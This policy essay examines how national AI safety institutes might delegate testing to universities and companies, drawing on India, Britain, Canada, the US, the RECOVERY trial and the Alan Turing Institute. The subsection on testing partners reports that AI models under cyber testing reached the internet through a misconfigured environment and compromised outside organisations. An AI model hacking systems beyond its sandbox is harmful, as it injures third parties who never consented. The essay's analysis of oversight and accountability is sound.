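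India also used its position as host of the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where Vaishnaw, the electronics minister, unveiled commitments on frontier AI that included evaluations in more languages. Cyrus Hodes, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, welcomed them but said they did not address how companies assess risks before deployment (The Tribune's *AISC, DGA Group convene industry leaders to address frontier AI safety*).

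Academic groups made contacts at the summit too. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre in California, helped host a session on cross-border AI crises. AI Safety Asia (2026), another of the hosts, argues that joint testing builds the trust officials need to compare information quickly in a crisis. If so, a country benefits most when the people who run the joint tests are also the people its government will call. A shared research project would go well beyond a conference session, and researchers on an IndiaAI grant might need approval for one.

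### An offer without a counterpart

Anthropic made India a more specific offer at the same summit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would like to work with India on testing models for safety and security risks, according to the Hindustan Times' *Keen to collaborate with India on safety, testing* (2026). Anthropic also announced an office in Bengaluru. Ten months later the institute had not opened, and India's ownership rules probably prevented the company's local subsidiary from becoming a spoke instead.

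The delay may have hurt India, because the American restrictions on foreigners came only four months after the offer. A working institute could not have overruled them, but it might have spent those months testing models and training staff, and would have had results to show when India asked for access again.

More routine opportunities are also easy to miss. Suppose a foreign institute is planning a new exercise and wants people who can review answers in Hindi. It could write to the electronics ministry, IndiaAI, the cyber security agency, the medical research council or a university. Each could help with part of the work, but a university could not share government data, and the medical council could not commit the cyber security agency's staff. The institute might reasonably decide to look for Hindi speakers in its own country instead.

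Chaudhuri warned in the Hindustan Times that India could also lose influence over standards. The bodies writing them include the American-led Pax Silica initiative, a United Nations dialogue and a new organisation led by China. According to Ayush, Sudeep Shrivastava of the IndiaAI Mission said in October 2026 that India should help shape rules that China and the United States might otherwise settle between themselves.

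The ministry could reduce these losses by naming an interim counterpart, with one official who can sign agreements and a few engineers on loan from universities. This would cost little, but it would not be enough to attract the most valuable partners. Some developers told the Centre for Future Generations that they worked with Britain's institute because it did the best work, not because it was first.

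### What direct links have produced

African researchers have gone furthest in building evaluations without a national institute in charge. Masakhane, a continent-wide research community, worked with foreign partners on AfroBench, which combines 22 datasets to test models in 64 African languages. It also led IrokoBench, for which people translated three existing tests into 17 languages. Direct links have thus produced broader language coverage than the official network, which has never covered more than 14 languages in one exercise.

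However, these benchmarks mostly measure what models can do, and many of their tasks began as English datasets. Masakhane used free credits from OpenAI to test models on Uhura, a benchmark of science questions and truthfulness in six languages. The models included OpenAI's own, and several co-authors worked for the company. IrokoBench relied on five short-term sources of support. Adan and colleagues found no African project that had secured computing power beyond its current funding, so researchers may be unable to repeat the tests when new models appear.

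The official channel has done better at applying the same safety tests, with human reviewers, in many languages at once. The network published three exercises in about eight months, but Adan and colleagues could find no new one by October 2026, 15 months after the third. The first two exercises also made little use of a hub's ability to keep secrets, because anyone could download the models they tested.

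Masakhane's projects are only indirect evidence about spokes, since no national hub was directing the researchers or restricting their contacts. A better test would give the same job and budget to a pair of institutes working through official channels and a pair of universities working directly. Each pair could build a benchmark for harmful requests that mix Hindi and English. The funders would compare how long each pair took, whether outsiders could reproduce its scores, whether developers fixed anything as a result, and whether anyone was still maintaining the benchmark two years later. If the universities did as well or better, a hub would have little reason to insist on handling work with public models, though it could still keep control of work with unreleased ones.

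## Does spreading the work slow it down?

A hub with many spokes can lose time while the government sets up the hub, while the hub gets money to the spokes, and while officials turn the results into advice. A government laboratory avoids only the delay in funding spokes, because it also needs a director and has to explain its findings to ministers. A slow start in a country that chose a hub is therefore weak evidence against hubs.

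### Four institutes compared

The table shows the number of months from each institute's announcement to its first director, its first research grants, and the first test results it published, alone or with other institutes.

| Country | Announced | First director | First research grants | First test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | January 2025 | None reported after 22 months | 8 months | None reported after 22 months |
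| Canada | November 2024 | 1 month, for the research programme only | 7 months | 3 months |
| Britain | November 2023 | Already in post at the taskforce | 17 months | 6 months |
| United States | November 2023 | 3 months | None for its consortium | 12 months |

India's eight months make it look faster than it was, because IndiaAI had opened the call for those projects before the government announced the institute. In Canada, two professors run CIFAR's part of the work, according to *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program* (Brooks, 2024), but the institute itself is part of a ministry. It published its first test results jointly with foreign partners at the Paris summit in February 2025, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. Britain's first results came out in the week of the Seoul summit in May 2024, according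 to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*.

The figures depend heavily on the starting date. Britain's first test results took 13 months instead of six if the count starts with the taskforce of April 2023. Canada's first grants took 14 months instead of seven if it starts with the April 2024 budget, which included the institute. The table covers only four countries, which also differ in budget and mandate, so it cannot show how much of any delay comes from the design.

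An early appointment may not last, either. Chris Fall resigned as director of the American centre in July 2026 after three months (Mullick 2026, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief*). The IndiaAI Mission, which is supposed to set up India's institute, had no chief executive until the government appointed Saurabh Vijay, who also runs the national identity authority (Hindustan Times, *India AI Mission gets new CEO*). Running both agencies may leave Vijay little time to open the institute.

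Comparisons within a country are more useful, because the budget and leadership stay roughly the same. Staff at Britain's institute published test results 11 months before it made its first grants, and Canada's institute also published joint results before CIFAR funded anyone. This suggests that central staff produce something sooner. However, a test can take only weeks, while a grant pays for a year or more of research, and Britain did not announce its grants fund until May 2024.

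Spreading the work can also save time, as it did in Canada. Canada's agreement with CIFAR began on 8 November 2024, the month of the launch, and CIFAR had the programme's leaders in place by 12 December. India instead tried to create a new hub and recruit its spokes at the same time.

### Getting money to the spokes

The time funders take to choose projects varies widely. Britain's Challenge Fund promises a decision within 12 weeks of submission, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund*. The Alignment Project, also led by the AI Security Institute, planned for 14 to 16 weeks between launch and decision but took more than six months to announce its awards. The institute's systemic safety grants took 11 months from announcement to awards, and IndiaAI's second call took 43 weeks from launch. Because the times vary so much within one institute, the delay seems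 to depend more on the procedure than on the decision to fund outsiders. However, the Challenge Fund's 12 weeks is a promise rather than a recorded time, and it excludes the time applicants spend writing.

A spoke may then have to wait for its money. India approved ₹9.9 billion (₹990 crore) for the five years from April 2023 for three university-led Centres of Excellence, which apply AI to agriculture, healthcare and cities. By August 2026, two-thirds of the way through that period, the government had released ₹2.33 billion (₹233 crore), or 23.5 per cent, according to Mukherjee in *Centre releases less than a fourth of AI CoE funds*. These centres do not work on AI safety, but each is led by one institution and works with universities, companies and public bodies, so they are a reasonable guide to how India funds research organised in this way.

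The government deliberately staged the funding, which explains part of the gap. In the first two financial years it released only ₹270 million, which went to groups of institutions competing to run the centres. If it had released two-fifths of the budget in those years, much of the money could have gone to groups that lost the competition. Since then, officials have checked the centres' progress and spending against approved milestones. Paying in stages lets a government stop funding a failing centre, but it also keeps the release rate low in the early years.

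Staging probably does not explain all of it. The centres received ₹2.06 billion in the 16 months from April 2025, or about ₹130 million a month. To release the rest by March 2028, the government would have to pay nearly ₹380 million a month, almost three times as much. It may plan to do so if the centres intend to buy expensive equipment late, but it gave parliament no timetable for the remainder. A fourth centre, for education, had received ₹430 million of its ₹5 billion.

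A published payment schedule would show whether 23.5 per cent was late. Each centre's bank balance would also help, because a centre with an empty account is waiting for officials to pay, while one that has spent little of its money is more likely to have trouble hiring people or buying equipment.

CIFAR also started slowly in Canada, so low rates are not unique to India. Researchers had probably received less money than CIFAR had awarded, because some of the projects last two years.

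Reviews can delay a spoke's work even when everyone follows the plan. If a hub pays in four instalments and the spoke waits two months for each of the three reviews between them, the project loses six months. The hub can avoid most of this delay by starting each review before the previous instalment runs out.

### A result in 98 days

The strongest evidence that dispersed research can be fast comes from medicine. In March 2020 researchers at the University of Oxford started RECOVERY, a trial of treatments for people in hospital with Covid-19. One team in Oxford coordinated it, and hospitals all over Britain enrolled the patients.

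REF 2021's *RECOVERY Trial*, a case study for Britain's national assessment of university research, gives the trial's main dates. The team completed a draft protocol on 10 March, enrolled the first patient on 19 March, and had 1,000 patients within 16 days. On 16 June, 98 days after the draft protocol, it announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and a fifth among those receiving oxygen. Universities write these case studies to show their work at its best, but independent accounts agree on these dates.

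The method was simple for the hospitals. A central system assigned each patient at random to usual care or to usual care plus one of the drugs, and the main question was whether the patient was alive 28 days later. The four original drugs shared one comparison group, twice the size of each treatment group. With 1,000 patients on each drug and 2,000 in the shared group, such a trial needs 6,000 people. Four separate trials with comparison groups of the same size would need 12,000.

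Spreading the work made the trial fast. By 8 June it had enrolled 11,303 patients at 175 hospitals, an average of about 65 each. No hospital could have detected the benefit of dexamethasone with 65 patients divided among five groups.

The trial also worked even though some hospitals did little. Knowlson and Torgerson (2020), in *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*, report that it enrolled only about 10 to 15 per cent of eligible patients, and that the rate at individual hospitals ranged from 3 to 80 per cent. A hospital that enrolled almost nobody delayed the result slightly but could not prevent it, whereas one late spoke was enough to hold up the whole 12-part report in the earlier example.

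Knowlson and Torgerson estimate that if hospitals had enrolled half of their eligible patients, the result could have come on 9 April and about 2,880 more people would have survived. That date is too early, because the trial measured deaths within 28 days and even the first patient would have been only 21 days into the trial on 9 April. But uneven participation still delays results, and a hub should expect it from its spokes.

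### Which of the conditions hold for AI safety

Glasziou and Tikkinen (2021), in *The RECOVERY trial platform*, attribute the trial's successful recruitment to simple designs, an existing clinical trials network and strong support from Britain's chief medical officers. They discussed their article with the trial's leaders, so it is not a detached account, but other evidence points the same way. The World Health Organization ran a trial with a similar protocol in more than 30 countries, but the extra countries and hospitals did not make up for the lack of a single national system. It had enrolled just over 14,000 patients by the end of January 2021, whereas RECOVERY had reached 20,000 by early December 2020.

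The simple protocol is the easiest condition to reproduce. The RECOVERY team wrote theirs in two days by adapting one from an earlier heart attack trial, and kept the paperwork so light that some hospitals with little research experience were among the best recruiters. A hub could send every spoke the same software, prompts and settings. If 12 spokes each ran 500 prompts on a model that gives a dangerous answer to 10 per cent of them, the combined estimate of that rate would have a standard error of 0.39 percentage points. If three spokes never reported, it would rise only to 0.45. Even if each spoke had only a 90 per cent chance of reporting on time, independently of the others, there would be about a 97 per cent chance that at least nine did.

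This works only when one spoke's results can replace another's. If each spoke tests a different language and the Telugu team is late, extra Marathi results will not replace the missing Telugu ones.

The trial's outcome measure, death, is harder to copy. Doctors do not disagree about whether a patient has died, so the hospitals did not have to agree on a definition. In the international network's third joint test, automated and human judgements of what an AI agent had done often differed. A cyber-attack task with a clear end point, such as retrieving a hidden file, comes closest to being as simple to judge. Whether a model is deceiving its users is much harder to judge, and a hub that rushed out a common protocol for measuring deception might quickly collect thousands of results that nobody could interpret.

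How soon the spokes get access depends on which AI model they are studying. Every hospital in the trial already had patients, and the health service could get dexamethasone easily. A university can likewise download an open-weight model on the day it is released. With an unreleased model, the spokes would have to wait while the hub negotiated access.

Most hubs have nothing like the clinical trials network. Participating hospitals already had research nurses, and the network could tell them which trial to put first. India's planned cells would be similar if the institute paid for their staff between urgent projects and could reassign them at short notice. Most project grants work differently, because the researchers have promised to spend their time on something else. The chief medical officers could also write to every hospital in the health service, whereas no official has similar influence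 over university departments and companies.

RECOVERY started quickly partly because its leaders had prepared for years. Peter Horby, one of its two chief investigators, had run trials during earlier epidemics and helped design the first Covid-19 trials in Wuhan. The team also borrowed parts of a dexamethasone protocol from the University of Nottingham. Measuring the trial's start-up time from 10 March leaves out this earlier work.

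### From result to advice

The researchers released their main findings without waiting for a journal, and the health service recommended dexamethasone within four hours. The journal published its first version a month later. Knowlson and Torgerson found only trivial differences between the early findings and the journal version, and estimate that more than 200 additional people in Britain would have died if the researchers had waited. Early release is riskier when the analysis is complicated, but a hub could at least require spokes to share preliminary results with it in confidence.

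AI safety institutes can also be quick when their own staff do the work, as Britain's was with Claude Mythos, but a finding still has to reach someone who can use it. A doctor who read the advice on dexamethasone could prescribe it that evening. But if 12 Indian universities found that a foreign model gives dangerous answers in mixed Hindi and English, the developer would have to fix the model, and officials would have to decide whether to warn the public in the meantime. Adding spokes barely lengthens this stage, but a hub that has not agreed in advance whom to contact could lose the time its spokes saved.

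### Work that can wait and work that cannot

The leading developers replace their best models faster than most grant programmes produce results. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 in the spring to GPT-6 Astra in September. If a call for proposals takes ten months, as IndiaAI's second one did, and the research takes a year, the results arrive after 22 months. A developer that releases a new model every five months would have replaced the model in the proposal about four times by then.

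The British institute found that two open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills. A government that learns of a dangerous skill in a closed model may therefore have about half a year before anyone can download something comparable. A trial as fast as RECOVERY would fit into that period, but a project that began with a ten-month call would not.

| Task | When the result is useful | Likely effect of a six-month delay |
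|---|---|---|
| Testing an unreleased model | Before the developer's launch, often within weeks | The public uses the model before anyone outside the company has checked it |
| Testing a new open-weight model | In the first weeks after release | Users have already copied and modified it |
| Advising ministers after an incident | Within days or weeks | Ministers decide without the evidence |
| Building a dataset in an Indian language | For as long as testers can keep the questions out of training data | One or two models go untested in that language |
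| Developing a new test method | For several years, if it works on later models | Small, unless an urgent test depends on it |
| Training researchers | Throughout their careers | A smaller pool of testers for half a year |

The first three tasks are badly delayed if the hub starts looking for spokes only when the need arises. They belong with the hub's own staff or with spokes that already have agreements, computing power and people on call. Even the Challenge Fund's 12 weeks would be too long for most of these tasks. An open-weight model is the best candidate for a joint effort because every spoke can start on the same day.

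The other three suit universities better, and a slower call for proposals may improve them if it lets the hub find teams it didn't already know. Delay still does some harm. A method for testing chatbots is less useful once most people use agents, and a student who can't get a post this year may join a developer instead.

The urgent tasks also depend on the slower ones. When a dangerous model appears, a hub can act quickly only if someone has already written a protocol, checked the dataset and trained people to run the test. India has spent nearly two years without a working hub, and the most serious loss may be the preparation its universities could have done in that time.

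## Who answers for work done outside the institute?

Well-prepared universities can produce a result within weeks, but a quick result can be wrong. Suppose an Indian university tests a medical chatbot for the safety institute and finds no serious fault. The institute passes the finding to the health ministry, which lets hospitals use the chatbot, and several patients then get dangerous advice in Marathi. The university can say the institute asked only for tests in Hindi and English. The institute can say it expected the university to point out such an obvious gap, and the ministry can say it followed expert advice.

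Political theorists call this the problem of many hands: so many people contribute to a decision that nobody seems fully responsible for it, even though several of them could have prevented the harm. It differs from the principal-agent problem, which arises because a hub and its spokes want different things, since here everyone may have wanted the chatbot to be safe. A government laboratory still has the problem of many hands, because ministers decide what to do with its advice, but the public at least knows which organisation ran the test.

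### Money, quality and harm

An institute can account well for its spending and badly for its science, so it helps to keep the duties apart.

| Subject | What someone has to explain | Who should explain it | Records they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Who received public funds, why, and how they spent them | The hub for the selection, the spoke for the spending | Applications, scores, declared interests, accounts |
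| Scientific quality | Whether the method was sound and the result correct | The spoke for the test, the hub for choosing and checking it | Protocols, data, code, logs |
| Harm | Why a warning was wrong, late or missing | The hub for passing it on, the ministry for acting on it | The date of each warning and of each reply |

Harm is the hardest of these to judge fairly. If a good test detects a certain fault nine times out of ten, a careful spoke will still miss it one time in ten. A hub that punished the spoke for this would mostly teach the others to report every doubtful result as a danger. False warnings also do damage, for example to a startup that loses its hospital customers. It is fairer to judge the spoke on whether it followed the agreed method and described the method's limits.

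A warning may also be missing because nobody tested for the danger. If the hub never assigned the test, only the hub, or the ministry that approved its work plan, can answer for the omission.

### Congress questions NIST's choice of partner

American legislators raised questions about money and quality before the US institute had awarded any grants. On 14 December 2023, House science committee members from both parties wrote to NIST about its planned research partnership with the RAND Corporation, a think tank. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that they criticised NIST for lacking transparency and for not announcing a competition for research grants linked to the new institute. The article describes RAND as tied to technology billionaires, the AI industry and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The legislators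 also complained that outside groups working on AI safety routinely "hide behind secrecy".

There is "significant disagreement" among experts about how to measure or even define safety problems, according to AIPressRoom. This makes the choice of partner more important than it would be in an established science, because an agency that picks a group is partly picking a view of what safety means. An open competition would let other views be heard, though the reviewers would also have their own views.

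NIST confirmed that it had received the letter and said it would respond. According to a second version of the article on RAND, a spokesperson added that the agency was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions. The spokesperson did not say whether officials had mentioned RAND when they briefed the committee's staff on 2 November. Five days after the letter, NIST asked outside experts and companies for their views on standards for evaluating and red-teaming models, though it may have planned to do so anyway.

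The legislators got a public assurance that the choice was still open, but no explanation of how NIST had come to consider RAND. Choosing a partner without a competition can be sensible, for instance if only one group has enough staff with security clearance. An agency that does so could publish its reasons before it pays, while it can still easily change course.

### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, shows that a hub can leave such questions unresolved for a long time. It is a charity that several universities helped found. Its core funding comes from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder.

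An independent panel assessed the institute in 2023 and, in EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), praised much of its research, including an AI system that could control a section of airspace in live trials. But the panel found it hard to tell how the institute had used its core funding, and a separate financial audit reached a similar conclusion. The institute also had no single process for checking the quality of the advice and technology it gave to others. A department that received poor advice from an institute team would therefore have struggled to find out who had approved it.

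Under the founding agreement, every board member could veto a decision, which made change slow. The founding universities still had this power although they no longer provided core funding. Some academics elsewhere saw the institute as a competitor for grants, and some officials found that it responded too slowly for their departments' needs. The panel also heard opposite views, and it recommended at least £15 million a year in further core funding if the institute met four conditions on governance, strategy and finance.

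The panel described fixing the problems as a "shared responsibility" of the institute and its funder, but it also named who had to carry out each main recommendation and often set a deadline. The institute had to produce a five-year financial plan by March 2024 and a new constitution by the end of that year. EPSRC had to fund the institute for several years at a time, because annual funding had prevented the institute from planning. By March 2024 Jean Innes, the chief executive, could report that the institute had substantially rewritten its constitutional documents.

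In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair to ask for a focus on defence and national security. He wanted leaders with a relevant background and said the government could review the institute's longer-term funding (LBC's *Chief of UK’s leading AI institute resigns after staff unrest*). In August staff complained to the Charity Commission about the institute's governance and culture, and warned that it might collapse. The commission opened a compliance case (Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure*, 2025), and Innes announced her resignation in September. That autumn, as a result of its restructuring, the institute closed, spun out or completed 78 research projects that did not fit its new direction (Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*).

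The ministry called the institute independent but thought it fair to have some input because the institute relied heavily on public money. In *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, an employee told Packer that a single focus was too narrow for a national institute. Both positions are reasonable, but they leave nobody clearly responsible for the work that stopped. If one of the 78 projects would have uncovered a danger in medical AI, Kyle could say he had asked only for a change of focus, the board could say it had followed the government, and the managers could say they had followed the board.

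UKRI commissioned another review, this time halfway through the funding period. According to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the reviewers found clear evidence of scientific excellence but judged the institute's strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". They wanted the institute to have a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. They also recommended reinstating external scientific advice and scrutiny, which implies that the institute was working without them, despite two years of attention to its purpose and leadership.

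The institute had until September 2026 to agree a plan with UKRI, which would then have it assessed independently. According to UA.News' *ATI head Williamson urges Britain to develop its own AI*, George Williamson, the new chief executive, has made national resilience the priority but counts climate problems as part of national security. An October job advertisement in The Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results* still lists environment and sustainability among the missions. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported on 30 November that a midterm review had found "positive progress" on value for money. This doesn't contradict the earlier verdict, because the institute could have improved and still fall short.

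A board, a research council, UKRI, a ministry and a charity regulator have all been responsible for overseeing the institute. More overseers do not guarantee better oversight, and they may weaken it if each assumes that another is checking the science.

### When a testing partner makes a mistake

Developers also hand work to outside organisations. In August 2026, Meta announced that one of its models had hacked another company during cyber security testing. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta attributed the model's internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent company that runs such tests. Irregular said it was the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed the week before.

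Anthropic had called its own case a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", which accepts part of the responsibility. Meta's statement attributed the error to Irregular. If Irregular was right that the problem was the same in both cases, the two accounts may differ more because of how each developer chose to describe it than because of what happened.

Irregular was responsible for the test environment. But Meta had chosen Irregular and given it a model to test for hacking skills, so Meta also had good reason to check that the model could not reach the internet. Such a check is more important because developers switch off safeguards for these tests, as OpenAI and Anthropic told Semafor (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). The company that the model attacked had not agreed to take part and could not easily tell who was at fault, so it would be fairest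 for the developer to answer to that company first and settle the cost with the tester afterwards.

A hub that gives a spoke a dangerous model to test would be in Meta's position. Their agreement could name one person who confirms that the environment is sealed and another who can stop the test. It also has to specify who pays for any damage. If a university with a £200,000 grant causes £5 million of damage, it may be unable to pay, so making the university liable by contract does little to protect the hub or the victim.

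Semafor reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. A tester with several clients can repeat the same mistake with each of them. Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests, according to a person familiar with the matter. A hub could reduce this risk by requiring every spoke to report a fault immediately, even one that has caused no harm, so that the hub can warn the other spokes.

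### Conflicts of interest

When a company acts as a spoke, keeping its staff away from tests of its own and its competitors' products may exclude the people who understand those products best. The hub could let them explain how the system works and have someone else design the test and decide whether the system passed.

Conflicts are less obvious when a company supplies money. Examples include OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project and Meta's $1 million for a Turing Institute fellowship programme that brings AI experts into public services (Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute fellowship programme boosted by $1m from Meta*). Meta's sum is small beside the institute's core funding, but it could matter if a fellow had to advise a hospital on whether to use one of Meta's models or a competitor's. The fellow could declare the funding and leave the advice to a colleague.

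The 2023 panel noted that partners may bring different priorities and sometimes limitations. For instance, it saw a possible tension between the institute's work with defence organisations and its work on responsible innovation. Public funders can also create conflicts, since a ministry that has already bought an AI system may not welcome a study of the system's failures.

In a country with few specialists, the same people may advise the government and work for organisations that receive its grants. Suppose a country has 40 AI safety experts, and half of them work at institutions with grants from the hub. If the government chose five of the 40 at random for an advisory panel, the chance that none of them came from such an institution would be about 2 per cent. A ban on all such connections would therefore leave the government with very few advisers.

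India's published lists contain one connection of this kind. B. Ravindran of IIT Madras sits on the Technology and Policy Expert Committee, and IIT Madras is a partner in Saakshya, the deepfake detection project that IIT Jodhpur leads. According to Business Standard, the committee's other academic is Rajat Moona, director of IIT Gandhinagar, and its industry members represent Nasscom, the Data Security Council of India and the Manufacturers' Association for Information Technology. IndiaAI's list of organisations selected in the same round as Saakshya includes none of these four.

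This overlap is not evidence of misconduct. The government named the project in October 2025 and announced the committee on 18 April 2026, so the committee could not have chosen it. IIT Madras is a large institution, and the project list does not include researchers' names. The committee's recommendations also do not bind the government, as an official explained in Hindustan Times' *‘Govt keeps options open for future AI legislation’*.

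The committee could still influence future research, because it looks for risks and gaps that the government may later pay someone to study. If it discussed a new programme on deepfakes, Ravindran could declare his institution's project and leave the room while the others advised on who should receive money. But only one academic would then remain, alongside representatives of industries that might sell or use the detectors. Rules that exclude members with a conflict of interest work better on a larger committee, or on one that can call in a foreign expert for a single agenda item.

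The choice of projects is harder to check. The Press Information Bureau announced that a "multi-stakeholder committee" provided technical expertise for evaluating the proposals, but it did not name the members. A rejected applicant therefore cannot tell whether any evaluator worked for a winning institution. The evaluators may well have declared their interests and stepped aside where necessary, but the public cannot confirm this.

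### Are several spokes harder to silence?

Supporters of a distributed institute can argue that spreading work across universities improves accountability. A single laboratory can hide a mistake from outsiders, but researchers at competing universities have the knowledge to find each other's mistakes and may gain from publishing them. A minister who dislikes a result can also put pressure on the head of one laboratory more easily than on a dozen universities with their own income and governing bodies.

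The Turing Institute's experience partly supports them. A letter from one minister helped set off changes that affected 78 projects. If universities across Britain had run those projects with their own money, Kyle would have had to persuade each university separately. The founding universities' vetoes made the institute slow, but a board with such vetoes might also have resisted him for longer. So the change that the 2023 panel rightly wanted, to improve decisions, may also make it harder for the institute to resist government pressure.

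However, redirecting an institute is much less serious than stopping its researchers from publishing evidence that a system is dangerous. Elected ministers may reasonably decide to spend public money on cyber defence instead of digital history, and voters can hold them to account for that choice. Kyle's letter was about the institute's purpose and leadership, so it is only indirect evidence of how well an institute would withstand pressure over a finding.

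Spokes that depend on the hub's money are also less independent than they look, because a minister can ask the hub to cut off all of them. In a December 2025 letter, two members of Congress questioned NIST's decision to end its award to the SMART USA Institute, which works on semiconductors, and objected to other decisions to halt or delay research programmes that Congress had authorised (Lofgren and Stevens, 2025). The letter does not show that NIST wanted to silence anyone, but a university that knows its award can end in this way may hesitate to publish something the government dislikes.

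Competition may not lead spokes to check one another's work much either. Researchers in a small field often review one another's grant applications, so criticising a colleague's work can put their own funding at risk. Other spokes may also be unable to check work on an unreleased model, because only one spoke has access to it. The argument for many spokes is therefore strongest when several of them can examine the same model and have money from more than one source.

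### Safeguards

NIST could have answered most of Congress's questions by publishing selection records. These could include the criteria, the number of applicants, the reasons for each award and the interests that reviewers declared. A hub might keep reviewers' names secret during the competition to protect them from lobbying, then publish the names together afterwards without linking anyone to a score. If an official spent half an hour explaining the decision on each of 400 proposals, the work would take 200 hours, or about five weeks. That seems reasonable for a hub that hopes to attract the same applicants again.

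A right to publish protects a spoke that has found something embarrassing. IndiaAI's grant terms for stress-testing tools already let researchers publish without its permission. For dangerous findings, an agreement could allow the hub a fixed period, say 90 days, to get a developer to fix the fault. The spoke could then publish its conclusion but leave out details such as successful jailbreaks. The right gives much less protection if the spoke has to apply for new money every year. A spoke with four years of guaranteed funding can publish an unwelcome result in its first year without risking its money for the second.

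Other researchers also need the data. Innovate UK's *UKRI publishes new research data policy* describes rules for funding opportunities that open from April 2027. The rules are meant to make data from publicly funded research easy to find, access and reuse, and they encourage researchers to share software. The policy covers the research councils and some other funders, so a safety institute inside a ministry might have to adopt a similar rule for its own grants. The institute could give approved researchers access to dangerous material in a secure room.

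Having a second spoke repeat the work is the most direct check on quality, and it can also improve work that nobody repeats. Suppose a spoke would save £5,000 by skipping its own checks, and the hub has a second spoke repeat one test in ten. If the repetition always exposes the missing checks, the first spoke gains by skipping them unless getting caught would cost it more than £50,000. Losing its next grant would usually be enough to deter it, but only if the hub acts on the results of the repeated tests.

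The second spoke must be able to criticise the first without risking its own funding. The hub could pay it the same amount whether or not it confirms the result, and publish both sets of findings. The hub also has to give the second spoke the instructions and enough data, but not the first spoke's conclusions.

An outside audit is better suited to examining spending than research. At the Turing Institute, a financial audit could establish that spending was hard to trace, but the institute still needed scientists to judge its research. A more ambitious evaluation covered the quantum technology hubs and training centres that EPSRC funded at more than 30 British universities between 2014 and 2024. News Anyway's *UKRI evaluation finds £300 million quantum investment created 74 spinouts* (2026) reports that a consultancy won the contract after a competition with three bids. The evaluation cost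 about £196,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the roughly £300 million that EPSRC invested.

The evaluators put the programme's benefits at £547 million and its costs at £442 million. But the benefits include gains expected in 2030 and 2031, and the costs will exceed the benefits if more than £105 million of the total does not materialise. The evaluators also found that 87 per cent of survey respondents from the research hubs credited the programme with improving the skills of the British workforce, though people who work in a programme are not its most neutral judges. UKRI, whose own spending was under review, announced the findings together with new money for the field. A safety hub could ask the national audit office or a parliamentary committee to choose the evaluators.

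An evaluation based on jobs and new companies would also overlook the purpose of safety research. The auditors could instead check a sample of old findings against later events. For example, if a spoke judged a model safe for farmers in 2026, farmers' complaints in 2027 would help show whether the spoke was right.

Reports to parliament require someone to explain these results in public, but members need enough information to ask good questions. In *Alan Turing Institute*, a minister's written answer given two months after Kyle's letter, Vallance (2025) explained that the government wanted the institute to move from a broad portfolio to a more focused model. The House science committee had a better chance of changing NIST's decision because it wrote before the agency had chosen a partner.

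A hub could make parliament's job easier by keeping a register of warnings. Each entry would record when a spoke reported a danger, which official received the report, what the official decided and when the developer or ministry replied. The hub could show the full register to a few members with security clearance and publish the number of warnings and the average delay. It could also list the tests it had considered and decided not to fund, to cover dangers that nobody had looked for. For the medical chatbot, the register would show whether anyone had proposed testing it in Marathi and who had turned the proposal down.
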